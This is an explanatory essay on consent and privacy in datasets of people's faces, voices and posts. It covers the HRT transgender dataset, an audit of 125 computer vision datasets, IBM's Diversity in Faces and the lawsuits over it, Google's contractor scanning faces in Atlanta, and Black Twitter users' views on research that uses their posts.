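Most of the strongest criticism came from people who were not in the videos. Keyes and Austin describe feeling rage, horror and violation on others' behalf. On a forum for transgender people, Paige (2017), in *Transgender YouTubers had their videos grabbed to train facial recognition*, called the spread of face databases "very creepy", while another member had never posted an identifiable photograph online and did not intend to. Jean Linis-Dinco, a data science researcher, wrote for Melbourne Law School that the work endangers transgender people, especially those who are not open about being transgender. These reactions show how members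 of the group understood the dataset, but not what the 38 people in the videos thought of it.

### Why the selection made the group feel targeted

The Duke cameras recorded whoever walked past, so a face in that dataset reveals little beyond a visit to the campus. Ricanek's team included people because they were transgender, so a relative or employer who recognises a face in their dataset learns that the person is transgender, even without a name. The people in the videos had accepted some of this risk by posting them, but they imagined an audience of mostly other transgender people. Keyes and colleagues argue that researchers can harm people by moving their material into a setting where others can use it against them. In this dataset, a video meant to reassure someone starting hormones became an example of disguise.

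Research that presents hormone therapy as a way of evading the police casts suspicion on everyone who takes hormones, including people outside the dataset, much as the claims about inbreeding reflected on Havasupai people who were not studied. Keyes and Austin connect this suspicion to an old stereotype of transgender people as deceivers. A team worried about disguise in general could have studied beards, weight gain or ageing alongside hormones. Because this team studied only hormones, transgender people could see that it had singled them out, even if it felt no hostility toward them.

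The results could also affect people who never posted a video, even if no one identifies the 38 people in the dataset. The team studied matching, in which a system compares two pictures and estimates whether they show the same person, though some commentators wrote as if the software could pick transgender people out of a crowd. Matching could still expose someone by linking a current photograph to an old one under a former name. Danielle gave the example of transgender soldiers who had not told the military, and said that many transgender people are terrified of online material that teaches others to "spot the trans person".

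There is a reasonable case for studying the problem, since a transgender traveller whose passport photograph predates treatment may fail a face check, and people already have trouble proving their identity to banks when systems handle gender badly. Ricanek, who is Black, compared the work to reducing racial bias in face recognition and argued that researchers must be "at the table" to make the algorithms work properly. Keyes responded by asking how many transgender scholars he had involved. If the team wanted to help transgender travellers, it could have asked some of them whether they wanted the help, and the 38 people in the dataset were few enough to write to individually. Ricanek told VentureBeat that he probably wouldn't do the work again.

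People who posted timelines around 2010 also could not know how much more dangerous visibility might become. Pinter, Scheuerman and Brubaker (2020) interviewed 15 transgender and non-binary people for *Entering Doors, Evading Traps*, and the participants described limiting what they disclosed online to find support without attracting abuse. By 2025 the US government was trying to end legal recognition of gender changes, and The Verge's *The future of being trans* reported that systems that had once made transgender people visible could now make them targets. 404 Media's *A 'Self-Doxing' Rave Helps Trans People Stay Safe Online* describes a New York workshop that teaches people to find and remove their personal information from the internet. Someone in Ricanek's dataset could follow all of the workshop's advice and still have no way to delete the copies on other researchers' computers.

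## What 125 computer vision datasets say about consent and notice

Ricanek's team collected unusual videos in a fairly ordinary way. Researchers in computer vision, the branch of AI that trains software to interpret images and video, often build datasets from pictures of people they never contact. In *From Human to Data to Dataset*, Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues (2023) studied how hard it would be for those people to find out where their pictures had gone. They examined 125 datasets, including the HRT Transgender Dataset, and found that the makers of only two mentioned consent.

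### How the team chose the datasets

The team started from a list of 753 datasets that an earlier study had gathered from computer vision conferences. They added the image and video datasets on Papers With Code, a community-run index of machine-learning research, and those on exposing.ai, a website where people can check whether any of six datasets contain their Flickr photographs. The combined list had 2,227 datasets.

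From these they took only datasets that showed people and used public data, meaning the web, public records, public places or existing public datasets. They picked 37 deliberately: the ten most cited, five more from exposing.ai, and 22 that the earlier study had analysed. They chose the other 88 at random, replacing any that turned out to contain no people.

Four researchers divided up the datasets. For each one, they read the original paper and the website, and opened the dataset itself if those left gaps. They recorded where the pictures came from, whether they showed ordinary people or celebrities, what the makers wrote about consent, removal and licences, and whether the makers had since withdrawn the dataset. The first author checked all 125 sets of notes, but the team did not measure agreement between readers.

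### Consent, notice and removal

The makers of 98 datasets (78.4 per cent) took pictures from public websites, most often YouTube, Google and Flickr. The makers of 20 datasets said only that their pictures came from the internet. Ordinary people appear in 101 datasets (80.8 per cent), so the "public data" is rarely limited to pictures of public figures such as politicians and film stars.

Of the 125 datasets, only FACEBOOK100 and Flickr1024 came with any mention of consent. The FACEBOOK100 team got permission from 50 people, but it is unclear whether their friends, who also appear in the dataset, agreed. The Flickr1024 team asked the copyright holders, who may not be the people in the pictures. FACEBOOK100 is therefore the only dataset with documented agreement from anyone it shows. Apart from these requests for permission, no team reported telling people that it had collected their pictures.

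Three teams offered to remove pictures, but two made the offer only to copyright owners. The third team, Celeb-DF's, invited anyone "uncomfortable about your identity shown in this dataset" to write to them. All three datasets consist mainly of famous people, who are the most likely to hear about a misuse of their faces.

An email address for removal requests is of little use to people who don't know they are in the dataset. They would have to learn that the dataset exists, find their picture in it, and then write to the right person. The tool on exposing.ai matches Flickr usernames, so it helps photographers more than the people they photograph, such as a wedding guest, who would first have to work out who took the picture.

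The problem grows with the size of the dataset. DataComp CommonPool, released in 2023, lists 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. When Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited it in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, users had downloaded the DataComp datasets about 2.2 million times. CommonPool's makers blurred faces by default, but the auditors estimate that the software missed at least 100 million faces, and anyone downloading the images can switch the blurring off. The platform that hosts CommonPool has a tool for finding and removing one's own data. Hong and colleagues argue that this is not meaningful consent, because people must first know that they are included and then do the work of getting out. Someone who found their medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier dataset of the same type, asked for their removal, and one of LAION-5B's makers replied that the website hosting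 the images was responsible.

Even a well-run removal service cannot delete other people's copies of a dataset. *HABIT* (2026), a dataset for training robots, promises to take down a person's recordings within fourteen business days, but its consent form warns participants that this will not remove copies held by others.

Scheuerman and colleagues found that dataset licences mostly protect the makers, though they could also protect data subjects by restricting what others do with the data. Of the 125 datasets, 48 came with a ban on commercial use, 23 with a requirement to give credit, and 16 with a disclaimer of legal liability. Only three had terms against harming the people shown or invading their privacy. One of these was Ricanek's, which forbade uses that would cause "humiliation, harassment, or mental anguish", although his team had left the videos in an open folder.

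### People with little power to object

Some of the 125 datasets show people in circumstances they might well want to keep private. They include the NIST Mugshot Identification Database, the Illicit Drug Abuse Face Database and the IIITD Plastic Surgery Face Database. As with the transgender dataset, recognising someone in one of these collections is enough to reveal private information, such as an arrest, a drug habit or an operation.

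The makers of the drug-use and plastic surgery datasets justified their scraping by saying that people upload their images voluntarily. The Gray Dataset uses photographs from Hot-or-Not, a site where visitors rated people's looks. Its makers made the stronger claim that users "waive their privacy expectations and agree to have their likeness criticized".

This is a strong form of implied consent, and it has two weaknesses. First, it assumes the person in the picture uploaded it. Four datasets in the sample drew on medical websites, where a clinic may have posted a patient's before-and-after photographs. People don't choose to have mugshots taken, and the police or a news site may publish them against their wishes. Second, uploading a picture for one purpose doesn't imply consent to another. Someone who invites strangers to rate her face for fun has accepted unkind comments, but she hasn't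 necessarily agreed to help train software.

People in these groups also risk much more by complaining than Hot-or-Not users do. To demand removal from a dataset of drug users, a person has to tell a stranger, in effect, that she is in it.

### One photograph in several datasets

Scheuerman and colleagues invented an events photographer called Jordan to explain how pictures spread, and the history of three real datasets shows what could happen to one of Jordan's photographs. Suppose Jordan posts wedding pictures on Flickr under a Creative Commons licence, and the bride's cousin is in one of them.

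Suppose a wedding photographer posts a picture of a guest on Flickr, and Yahoo includes it in YFCC100M, a collection of Flickr images and videos for research on recognising objects. A University of Washington team then builds MegaFace from YFCC100M to get faces of people who are not celebrities. Its software discards pictures without faces, along with accounts that have few pictures, because a larger account is more likely to show the same person several times. A busy wedding photographer's account would pass this filter. Other researchers take faces from MegaFace to make DiveFace, a dataset for recognising people of different ethnicities. If the guest's face is among them, it is now in three datasets, two of which serve a purpose that the makers of YFCC100M did not have in mind.

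MegaFace closed in June 2020. Its makers had run it as a competition, considered the task accomplished, and no longer wanted to pay for the servers. Reporters had criticised it the year before for breaching licences and for its use in surveillance. The closure did not remove the cousin from DiveFace, whose users now get the same pictures from YFCC100M. Deleting the album from Flickr would not help much, since researchers seldom check whether the originals are still online.

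Twenty-two of the 125 datasets drew on other people's earlier datasets, and the makers of only three of the 22 discussed the earlier dataset's licence. Even a person who had agreed to the first use of their data would probably never hear of the later ones.

Besides MegaFace, four datasets in the sample had been withdrawn by their makers: the HRT dataset, the Duke footage, Tiny Images and MS-Celeb-1M. The Duke team had gone beyond what its ethics board approved, and the professor who supervised the work apologised. Tiny Images contained 80 million thumbnails, some with offensive labels, and its makers publicly asked everyone to delete their copies. Microsoft quietly withdrew MS-Celeb-1M in June 2019. It was supposed to contain celebrities, but its makers also counted journalists, activists and researchers as celebrities.

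Citations of MS-Celeb-1M rose from 239 in 2019 to 394 in 2021, and those of the Duke dataset from 337 to 552. These figures overstate continued use, since some papers cite a dataset only to criticise it, as Scheuerman and colleagues do. But MS-Celeb-1M is still in use. *How Private is Private?* (2026), which compares methods of disguising faces, includes images from MS1MV2, a dataset derived from it. The researchers acknowledge that nobody obtained individual consent for any of their sources. They release only a list of file names and tell users to get the images from the original providers. Microsoft stopped providing MS-Celeb-1M seven years ago, so users depend on versions that other people kept.

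### How much silence proves

The study of the 125 datasets covers what researchers reported, and some may have asked for consent without saying so. Evidence from data visualisation, a neighbouring field, suggests that such omissions are common. *More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!* (2026) examined papers from a leading conference in that field. Of the 189 that reported experiments with, or feedback from, outside participants, 26 gave satisfactory information on ethics approval and consent. Most of the researchers behind the other 163 presumably did have their participants' agreement.

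That comparison is less reassuring for scraped photographs. People who take part in an experiment know about the study even if the paper doesn't mention consent, because they have to turn up and do something. Someone whose picture is copied by a program may never find out. Getting permission from thousands of strangers on the web would also take a lot of work, and a team that had done it would have good reason to mention it. If a paper about a scraped dataset doesn't mention consent, that is therefore fairly strong evidence that the team didn't get it, though not proof in any single case. Ricanek, for instance, said he had written to some of the people in his videos.

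The deliberate choice of 37 datasets has little effect on the consent rate. Even if both datasets that mention consent were among the 88 random ones, the rate there would be just over 2 per cent. The restriction to public data matters more. The team excluded datasets that researchers recorded with volunteers in a laboratory, where consent is more common, so the figures do not describe computer vision as a whole. They also cover only images and video.

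*On Responsible Machine Learning Datasets with Fairness, Privacy, and Regulatory Norms* (Mittal, Thakral and colleagues, 2023) was not limited to public data. It scored 52 face datasets and eight collections of chest X-rays, giving one point each for institutional approval, consent, and a way to correct or remove data. The average was 0.58 out of 3, and 31 of the 60 datasets have a published score of zero. Only Casual Conversations, made by Facebook, got all three points. This study, too, counted anything not mentioned as absent, and some hospitals may lawfully share X-rays without consent once they have removed patients' names.

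### Whether practice has changed

Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues (2025), in *TEDI*, reviewed the documentation of 114 datasets containing human voices. They used a lenient test, counting a dataset as addressing consent if its documentation answered any one of nine questions on the subject. The makers of scraped and derived datasets still largely ignored consent and privacy, while teams that recorded people directly or recruited volunteers online were more likely to discuss ethical matters in general. Scraping dominates among datasets of more than 1,000 hours, but Common Voice has over 30,000 hours of recordings donated by volunteers. Most of the datasets reviewed had more than ten citations by August 2024, so the review is weak evidence about the newest ones.

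In a smaller, more recent audit, *Queer inclusion in speech datasets*, Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026) found that the makers of three of eight speech datasets disclosed an ethics review. Two of the three were small collections by researchers who belong to the queer community. The auditors caution that large companies may review projects internally without saying so.

Web scraping also continues where website owners have forbidden it. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) looked at the 50 web domains that supply the most images to an English-language part of CommonPool, and found that 60% of the images from those domains came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping. This undermines the usual case for implied consent, which relies on a site's terms. The study concerns the owners of images and websites, though, and website owners who permit scraping have not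 asked the people in the pictures either.

Some dataset makers now state that they did not ask for consent. Many fill in a datasheet, a standard questionnaire about how they made a dataset, which includes a question about consent. In the datasheet for *MONET* (2026), a large collection for training image generators, the team answered "Consent was not collected by us". The team held no formal ethics review, because the images were already public, and promises to honour "reasonable removal requests" in later versions. Such a statement leaves less doubt about what happened than silence would, but it does not inform the people in the pictures.

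*So-Fake* (2025) is a dataset for detecting faked images on social media. The researchers explained the study to the people who labelled and compared images, told them that taking part was voluntary, and obtained their consent. They did not ask the people in the social media posts, saying that the posts were public and that the team had no direct contact with them. This reasoning makes consent depend partly on direct contact, even though the labellers' task was low-risk and the people in the posts could find that researchers had made doctored versions of their photographs.

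Other teams have tried to limit the spread of data whose origin they could not establish. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) used existing images because the researchers lacked the resources to photograph people with the condition or ask them for pictures. They could not tell whether the people had consented, so they did not share the images. *CANDOR* (Muller and Ortiz Barrañón, 2026) combines recordings of people with dysarthria, a disorder that makes speech slurred or hard to control. Muller and Ortiz Barrañón hold consent records for only a small subset of the collections they used. The original researchers may have obtained consent for the rest, but someone who builds on their work can't easily check this or see what the speakers agreed to.

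These recent datasets are not a random sample, so they cannot show how common each practice has become. Together with the audits, they suggest that researchers document consent somewhat better than they used to, but that those who take pictures from the web still rarely ask for consent.

### From research papers to surveillance patents

People who do not know they are in a dataset cannot object to what others build with it. Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues studied one important use in *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (*Nature*, 2025). According to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, they analysed more than 19,000 papers from a long-running series and more than 23,000 patents. Trinity College Dublin, where Birhane works, says the patents are downstream of the papers and the study covers four decades.

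A press release from Nature Asia (2025) reports that the number of papers feeding into surveillance-related patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. The United States and China produced far more of these papers than any other country. In a random subset of 100 papers and patents, 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents involved extracting data about people, such as their faces, their everyday activities, or the homes, streets and offices they were in.

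The researchers read this subset by hand because the wording of such papers can be misleading. Computer vision researchers often call anything their software finds an "object", including a person. Co-author Myra Cheng argued in an interview about an earlier version of the study, 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, that this wording makes it easier to ignore the consequences for people, especially marginalised groups.

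The 90 per cent figure includes software that few would call surveillance, such as pedestrian detection that lets a car brake. A patent that builds on a paper doesn't show that anyone made or sold the invention, and the growth in linked papers partly reflects the growth of the field. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used a narrower category in its study of papers from 2015 to 2019. It counted algorithms such as face recognition that could be used to monitor individuals or groups, and noted that many of their uses are benign, such as tagging friends in photographs.

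Kalluri and colleagues also traced papers rather than datasets, so their study cannot show whether a particular person's picture contributed to a patent. There is more direct evidence of harmful use for two of the withdrawn datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and the footage of students walking across Duke's campus. Scheuerman and colleagues cite reports that Chinese surveillance programmes aimed at the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, used both.

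## Photographs and face scans collected to reduce racial bias

Face recognition often makes more mistakes on darker-skinned people, partly because developers have trained it mostly on pictures of lighter-skinned people. One remedy is to collect more pictures of darker-skinned people. In 2019 two projects with this aim caused public anger. IBM measured about a million faces in Flickr photographs without asking the people in them, and released the measurements. Months later, a newspaper reported that a contractor working for Google had given homeless Black people in Atlanta $5 gift cards in return for scans of their faces.

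### Why errors create a demand for faces

The best-known evidence of the problem is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used 1,270 official portraits of members of parliament from six countries, and a dermatologist classified the skin types. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men, but IBM's program, which had the highest error rate, misclassified 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women.

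Developers train a program to tell faces apart by giving it examples, so it learns less about kinds of faces that rarely appear in them. *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019), the paper that announced IBM's collection, compared eight well-known face datasets. In six of them, more than 80 per cent of the faces were lighter-skinned, and in one the figure was 94.6 per cent. The comparison is rough because the makers of these datasets did not all classify skin colour in the same way.

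The gap has not closed. In December 2025, results became public from the National Physical Laboratory's tests of the software that British police use to search a national database of photographs. When set to accept weaker matches, the software wrongly returned a match in 5.5 per cent of searches for Black people who were not in the database, compared with 4 per cent for Asian people and 0.04 per cent for white people. For Black women the figure was 9.9 per cent. These figures don't show whether the technology has improved since *Gender Shades*, because finding a person in a database is a different task from guessing gender.

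### How IBM made Diversity in Faces

IBM's researchers started from YFCC100M, the Yahoo collection that also supplied MegaFace. *YFCC100M* (2015) reports that the collection consists of about 99.2 million photographs and 800,000 videos that Flickr users uploaded between 2004 and 2014. IBM's software went to each photograph's web address and downloaded the picture if it was still there under a Creative Commons licence. It then looked for faces and discarded any that were blurred, too small, in black and white or turned away from the camera, which left about a million.

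The software took ten kinds of measurement from each face, including the distances between features, symmetry, and skin colour. To estimate skin colour, it found the skin on the chin, cheeks and forehead and calculated an angle for each pixel:

ITA = arctan((L − 50) / b) × 180 / π

The individual typology angle (ITA) estimates skin tone from a pixel's lightness (L) and yellowness (b). Darker skin gets a lower angle: a pixel with L = 70 and b = 15 has an angle of about 53 degrees, while one with L = 40 and the same b has an angle of about −34. The software combined the angles into a single score for the face. Poor lighting in a photograph could give a person the score of someone with darker skin. For age and gender, the team used an existing program that they thought was "not likely to be fair", because its makers had trained it on a narrow set of pictures.

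IBM measured a million faces in the name of diversity, and wanted other researchers to use the measurements to check how varied their own datasets were. It did not try to collect more of the faces that earlier datasets lacked, such as those of darker-skinned people. Merler and colleagues say that they did not select photographs by facial features, and that the dataset is not fully balanced because its makeup depends on who used Flickr.

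### What the licences allowed and who was not asked

Many Creative Commons licences require anyone who reuses a photograph to credit the photographer, and some forbid commercial use. In March 2019 NBC News reported that IBM had used Flickr photographs for facial recognition without the knowledge of the people in them. Price (2019) summarised the findings for Fortune in *Millions of Flickr Photos Were Scraped to Train Facial Recognition Software* and noted that IBM had not obtained express consent from the photographers either. According to Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019), many photographers said they had never imagined their pictures would be used this way.

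David Harlow, who writes a blog on health care law, thought the reporting was exaggerated. In *IBM's Facial Recognition Database* (Harlow, 2019), he objected that IBM had licensed the photographs, not scraped them. IBM's program did scrape them, since it copied photographs from web pages in bulk, but it copied only those with a licence. Harlow's point is a fair answer to anyone who thinks IBM ignored the photographers' terms altogether.

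IBM may still have breached some of those terms. Adam Harvey, who also investigated the Duke footage, found that many of the licences required credit and that IBM had given none. In *IBM Diversity in Faces* (Harvey, 2021), he estimates that this could amount to hundreds of thousands of violations. Ryan Merkley, then president of Creative Commons, suggested that US fair use law might permit the copying whatever the licence said. Creative Commons later advised that dataset makers must meet the licence's conditions where copyright applies, and that linking to a page with the photographer's details may sometimes be enough.

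Two Flickr users from Illinois, Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, later sued several companies over IBM's dataset. According to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's ruling in *Vance v. Microsoft* (2022), the dataset included at least 61 of Vance's photographs, some of himself and at least one of people he did not know, and 24 of Janecyk's. Janecyk photographed people on the streets of Chicago and did not know most of their names, so even if IBM had written to him, he could not have passed the request on to them.

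Harvey found that "party", "family", "wedding" and "friends" were among the ten most common tags in a sample of the photographs, so many of the people in the dataset were probably guests and relatives, who had even less reason than the photographers to think about licences.

### Getting out of the dataset

IBM told Price that "individuals can opt-out of this dataset", but to do so, a photographer had to email IBM links to the pictures. IBM did not publish the names of the Flickr accounts it had used and gave the dataset only to researchers, so people had no simple way to find out which links to send. According to Robitzki, in *Finders Keepers*, NBC News found that one photographer had more than 1,000 pictures in the dataset and that IBM deleted only four of them. Harvey later made part of the list searchable.

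Restricting access offered some protection. Researchers had to fill in a questionnaire, promise to use the dataset only for non-commercial research, and agree not to identify anyone. IBM also knew who was requesting the data. But the people in the pictures could not look through the dataset. IBM could have let them search for their own pictures without giving them everyone else's.

The questionnaire also did not keep the dataset away from commercial projects. In February 2019 a contractor working for Microsoft obtained it while comparing face-recognition products, including one that Microsoft was considering buying. He rejected the pictures because they did not look like passport photographs. An intern at Microsoft Research also downloaded the dataset, for a study of how race and gender affect people's judgements of whether two faces match. She gave up after about half an hour because she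 needed several pictures of each person. Neither was interested in IBM's face measurements. Microsoft later found the intern's copy on a server in New York but could not establish where the contractor had stored his.

### How the lawsuits ended

Illinois law protects people's faces separately from the copyright in photographs of them. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 forbids a company to collect a scan of someone's face geometry without written notice and a written release. In *Vance v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2020), Vance sued on behalf of all Illinois residents whose faces IBM had scanned. He alleged that IBM had never told him about the scanning or asked for his consent. He sought $5,000 for each intentional violation or $1,000 for each negligent one, and a court order making IBM retrieve the data from everyone who had received it.

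Illinois residents also sued Microsoft, Amazon, Google and the face-recognition company FaceFirst over their use of the dataset. Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* reports that the parties agreed to end the cases against IBM and FaceFirst. Microsoft and Amazon won before trial. The judges found that the relevant events had not taken place mainly in Illinois. They also found that the companies had not profited unjustly, because their staff had neither used the face measurements nor improved any product with the dataset.

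Google also won at first, in March 2024, but the plaintiffs amended their complaint, and a judge allowed a narrower version to go ahead (Konnath 2024, *Google Must Face Trimmed BIPA Suit Over IBM Dataset*). The two sides then settled on undisclosed terms (Biometric Update, *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias*). None of the five cases ended with a ruling on whether IBM should have asked the people in the photographs. The law gave the plaintiffs some leverage, but a person whom Janecyk had photographed on a Chicago street would have had to learn that she was in the dataset before she could use it.

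### Google's face scans in Atlanta

Google used workers employed by Randstad, a recruitment firm, to collect face scans for face unlock, a feature that unlocks its Pixel phone when it recognises the owner. In October 2019 the *New York Daily News* published accounts by people who had done the work. DiversityInc notes that most of the main sources were anonymous, so what follows is allegation except where Google confirmed it.

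The workers said they had orders to look for people with "darker skin tones". They approached students, homeless people in Atlanta, and people attending the BET Awards, a Black entertainment event. According to Fortune's *Why did Google offer black people $5 to harvest their faces* (2019), the workers offered a $5 gift card for filling in a survey and playing a "selfie game". The phone captured images of people's faces while they followed a dot on its screen, and many later said they had not known this.

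In Blavity's *Google Reportedly Tricked Black Homeless People To Collect Darker Skin Tones*, former workers said their supervisors had told them to invite people to "play with the phone for a couple of minutes". They also described rushing people past the consent form and telling them they could exchange the gift card for cash. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Randstad allegedly instructs workers to target people of color* (2019) summarises similar accounts, including pressure to sign the form without reading it. One former worker said workers were told to approach homeless people, as "the least likely to say anything to the media". Another said that homeless people and students were more likely to want the card.

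Google's role is unclear from the accounts. Some workers said Google managers directed the project, while one source said no Google manager was present when the instruction about homeless people was given.

Atlanta's city attorney, Nina Hickson, wrote to Google asking why the city should think the report was inaccurate. According to 11Alive, a local television station, she called the possible exploitation of vulnerable residents "profoundly alarming" and added that homeless people "do not lose any of their constitutionally protected rights to dignity and respect". The letter put the city's authority behind people who would have found it hard to challenge Google themselves. But the city could respond only after the face scans had reportedly been collected, whereas the Havasupai council had a chance to refuse before anyone drew blood.

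Google suspended the collection and began an investigation. *How an Attempt at Correcting Bias in Tech Goes Wrong* (Route Fifty, 2019) quotes a spokeswoman as saying that the alleged conduct would breach the company's requirements for volunteer studies and the training it had given. Later, according to WTSP, a Florida television station, Google said its investigation had found violations by the contractor and that it was changing how it gathered face data. Google thereby admitted that something went wrong in the collection, but it didn't confirm every worker's account, and it placed the fault with Randstad's side of the project.

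### Signatures, payment and need

IBM had licences from the people who uploaded the photographs it used, but no agreement from the people in them. Google's contractor had signed forms from the people whose faces it scanned, but if the workers' accounts are accurate, many who signed thought they were playing a game. Someone who does not know that a phone is recording her face has not consented to a face scan, even if she signed a form. The Havasupai, by contrast, knew that researchers were taking their blood and disputed only what the researchers did with it afterwards.

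Even if the workers had explained everything, the gift cards could have weakened the consent of people who needed the money. Research ethicists worry about *undue inducement*, which means offering a reward so attractive that people ignore risks they would otherwise refuse to take. A five-dollar card may be harder to turn down for a homeless person with no money for a meal than for someone with a job.

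Yet refusing to pay poor people, or leaving them out because they are poor, would be worse for them. An honest offer of money gives a person another option without removing any, whereas Nguyen's mugger threatens to leave the victim worse off if he refuses. People in need accept unpleasant paid work every day, and few of us think their need makes those agreements worthless. They are entitled to judge for themselves whether a few minutes of their time and a scan of their face are worth $5.

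Payment need not undermine consent, but the alleged reasons for choosing homeless people do. If a collector seeks out people because they are unlikely to complain, or because they badly need a small sum, their weak position makes the collection cheap and safe for the company. It would have been fairer to make the same offer, with the same explanation, to darker-skinned people who could easily refuse. If they had accepted, Google would have had good evidence that the terms were reasonable. If most had said no, it would have learned that $5 was too little, or that people did not want to give a company scans of their faces.

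People who played the selfie game could not withdraw any more easily than the people in IBM's photographs. They had met a worker in person, but if they did not know that the phone had captured their faces, they had no reason to ask for deletion.

### Inclusion and surveillance

Some critics object to the aim as well as the methods. *Data, Power and Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Leavy, O'Sullivan and Siapera, 2020) quotes the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, who asks what inclusion means for people if it makes them "more accurately identifiable" in an unjust society. If police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely than white ones, software that recognises Black faces better will help them do so. Residents who let researchers photograph or scan their faces might then have helped improve a system that police use against them.

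Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) argue in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* that disadvantaged communities can reasonably distrust new requests for their data, because governments and companies have often subjected them to invasive data collection while promising better services. They also warn that data collected for one purpose ends up being used for others. The US government built a tool called PATTERN in 2019 to estimate how likely federal prisoners were to reoffend and to guide their rehabilitation. In March 2020, officials began using it to help decide which prisoners could move to home confinement during the pandemic, although it was not designed for that.

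The main reply is that the systems still affect people who are left out of the data. *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (Field, Blodgett and colleagues, 2021) reviewed research on race in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. Programs that analyse grammar did badly on African American English when developers had trained them on the English of white Americans. Software for detecting abusive posts was more likely to label tweets as offensive if they had features of African American English.

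Gaps in data can also lead to worse care. Andrus and Villeneuve describe how many US states and local authorities failed to record patients' race early in the COVID-19 pandemic, although the federal health agency had asked them to. For a time, this hid that Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were especially vulnerable. A Black patient who objected to giving her race might have had good historical reasons, but officials can more easily overlook people like her when nobody records race.

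There are reasons both for and against collecting more diverse face data for police searches. Better training data might protect a Black woman from suspicion by preventing the software from wrongly matching her to a photograph in the police database. But police who trust a more accurate tool may use it more often, and on more people like her. The case for including people like her in the data is much simpler for a phone that she chooses to unlock with her face, since she decides whether to use the feature and suffers directly if it doesn't work.

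### When collection would benefit the group

A larger dataset helps only if missing data caused the problem. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported that an algorithm used in American health care underestimated how ill Black patients were. The algorithm used medical costs as a measure of need, and the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones. Adding more records from Black patients would not have corrected this. Field and colleagues also report that people labelling tweets were less likely to mark African American English as offensive when told which variety of English it probably was. The researchers could reduce that bias by changing the instructions, without collecting more tweets.

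Where missing data causes racial bias, a company can still ask people for much less than IBM or Google took. Buolamwini and Gebru needed only 1,270 portraits of politicians to expose large errors, because testing a system takes far fewer faces than training one. Andrus and Villeneuve write that interviews and small studies can also reveal unequal treatment. A company could use these methods to find where its product fails, then ask the people affected whether they want it to work better on them. Some might want a phone that recognises them but refuse to help build a police system, so a company that intends to supply both should tell them.

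People who agree also need some assurance that the purpose won't change. IBM's terms banned commercial use and identification, yet a contractor who was comparing commercial products passed its checks. Andrus and Villeneuve recommend telling people how their data has been used and asking them from time to time whether they are still willing. A company can do this if it recruited volunteers and kept their contact details, but it was nearly impossible for IBM, which did not know who most of the people in its photographs were.

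Finally, the improvement has to reach the people who supplied the data or others like them. Face unlock that works on darker skin would benefit darker-skinned owners of a Pixel phone, but probably few of the homeless people who were offered $5 gift cards in Atlanta. IBM's measurements could help only if other developers used them to make their datasets more varied, and neither of the Microsoft downloads led to that. If a company published its error rates for each skin tone before and after collecting more data, people could at least check whether the product had improved. Other teams have since built datasets for testing fairness from recordings of paid volunteers who signed consent forms, so the need for more varied faces does not justify collecting them without consent.

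## How Black Twitter users and others view research on their data

The wedding guests in IBM's photographs and the homeless people whom Google's contractor reportedly scanned had little chance to say what they thought of the data collection. Researchers have interviewed and surveyed other people, mostly social media users, about research that uses their data. Much of the interview evidence comes from *Black Twitter*, a loose community of Black users of Twitter (now X).

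People on Black Twitter find each other through hashtags, jokes and shared references, with no membership list or private area. CU Boulder's *How Black Twitter has become the new 'Green Book'* (2021) dates the first articles about the community to around 2008. People on it recommend hairdressers and therapists, comment together on television dramas, warn each other about racist businesses and organise protests. Chance and Chang's *Re-imagining Virtual Communities* (2025) reports that about 25 per cent of US Twitter users were Black by 2010, compared with about 13 per cent of the population. Posts on Black Twitter were public, and Twitter supplied posts in bulk through its API, an interface that lets programs request data, so researchers could study the community without speaking to anyone in it.

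### Why outside researchers seemed "colonizing"

In *This Isn't Your Data, Friend*, Klassen and Fiesler (2022) interviewed people who take part in Black Twitter about their views on research and researchers. Shamika Klassen is Black and Casey Fiesler is white, and both worked at the University of Colorado Boulder. Whether participants minded a researcher using their posts depended on the kind of post and on who the researcher was, and they did not want one rule for every project.

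Chance and Chang quote a passage reporting that several participants felt white people's research on Black Twitter "seemed colonizing". One participant did not mind Black academics studying these experiences, because those academics shared the experiences and because academia needed to hear their voices. The participants' complaint is closer to Linda Tuhiwai Smith's account of research than to Couldry and Mejias's theory of capitalism. Chance and Chang present it alongside a remark by Cindy Peltier, a scholar of Indigenous research methods, about people who took information and published whatever they wanted without consulting the community.

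Participants also advised researchers to learn the culture, get to know the community before studying it, and be open about their work. Using consent forms is separate from taking these steps. The advice is hard to follow when building large datasets, because a team that collects posts from a thousand communities cannot get to know each one.

### Being watched

The title of the 2022 paper repeats a remark from an earlier round of interviews that Klassen held in August and September 2020. *More than a Modern Day Green Book* (Klassen, Kingsley and colleagues, 2021) reports on these interviews, which had 18 participants. Klassen asked them about the benefits and problems of Black Twitter in general. Participants mentioned researchers, along with journalists, racists and the police, when they described outsiders looking in.

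One participant believed that the FBI or CIA was tracking Black activists, and described people who studied how Black users talked and then impersonated them. Another mentioned attempts to monitor protest groups and identify their leaders. A third recalled a white researcher who had collected every tweet with #BlackInTheIvory, a hashtag that Black academics used to describe racism in universities. The researcher invited anyone interested in the data to get in touch, and people replied, "this isn't your data friend".

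Like many dataset makers, this researcher gathered public posts and offered the collection to others, though on a small scale. Users could object because they saw the announcement. The people in Ricanek's videos had no such chance until a reporter contacted some of them.

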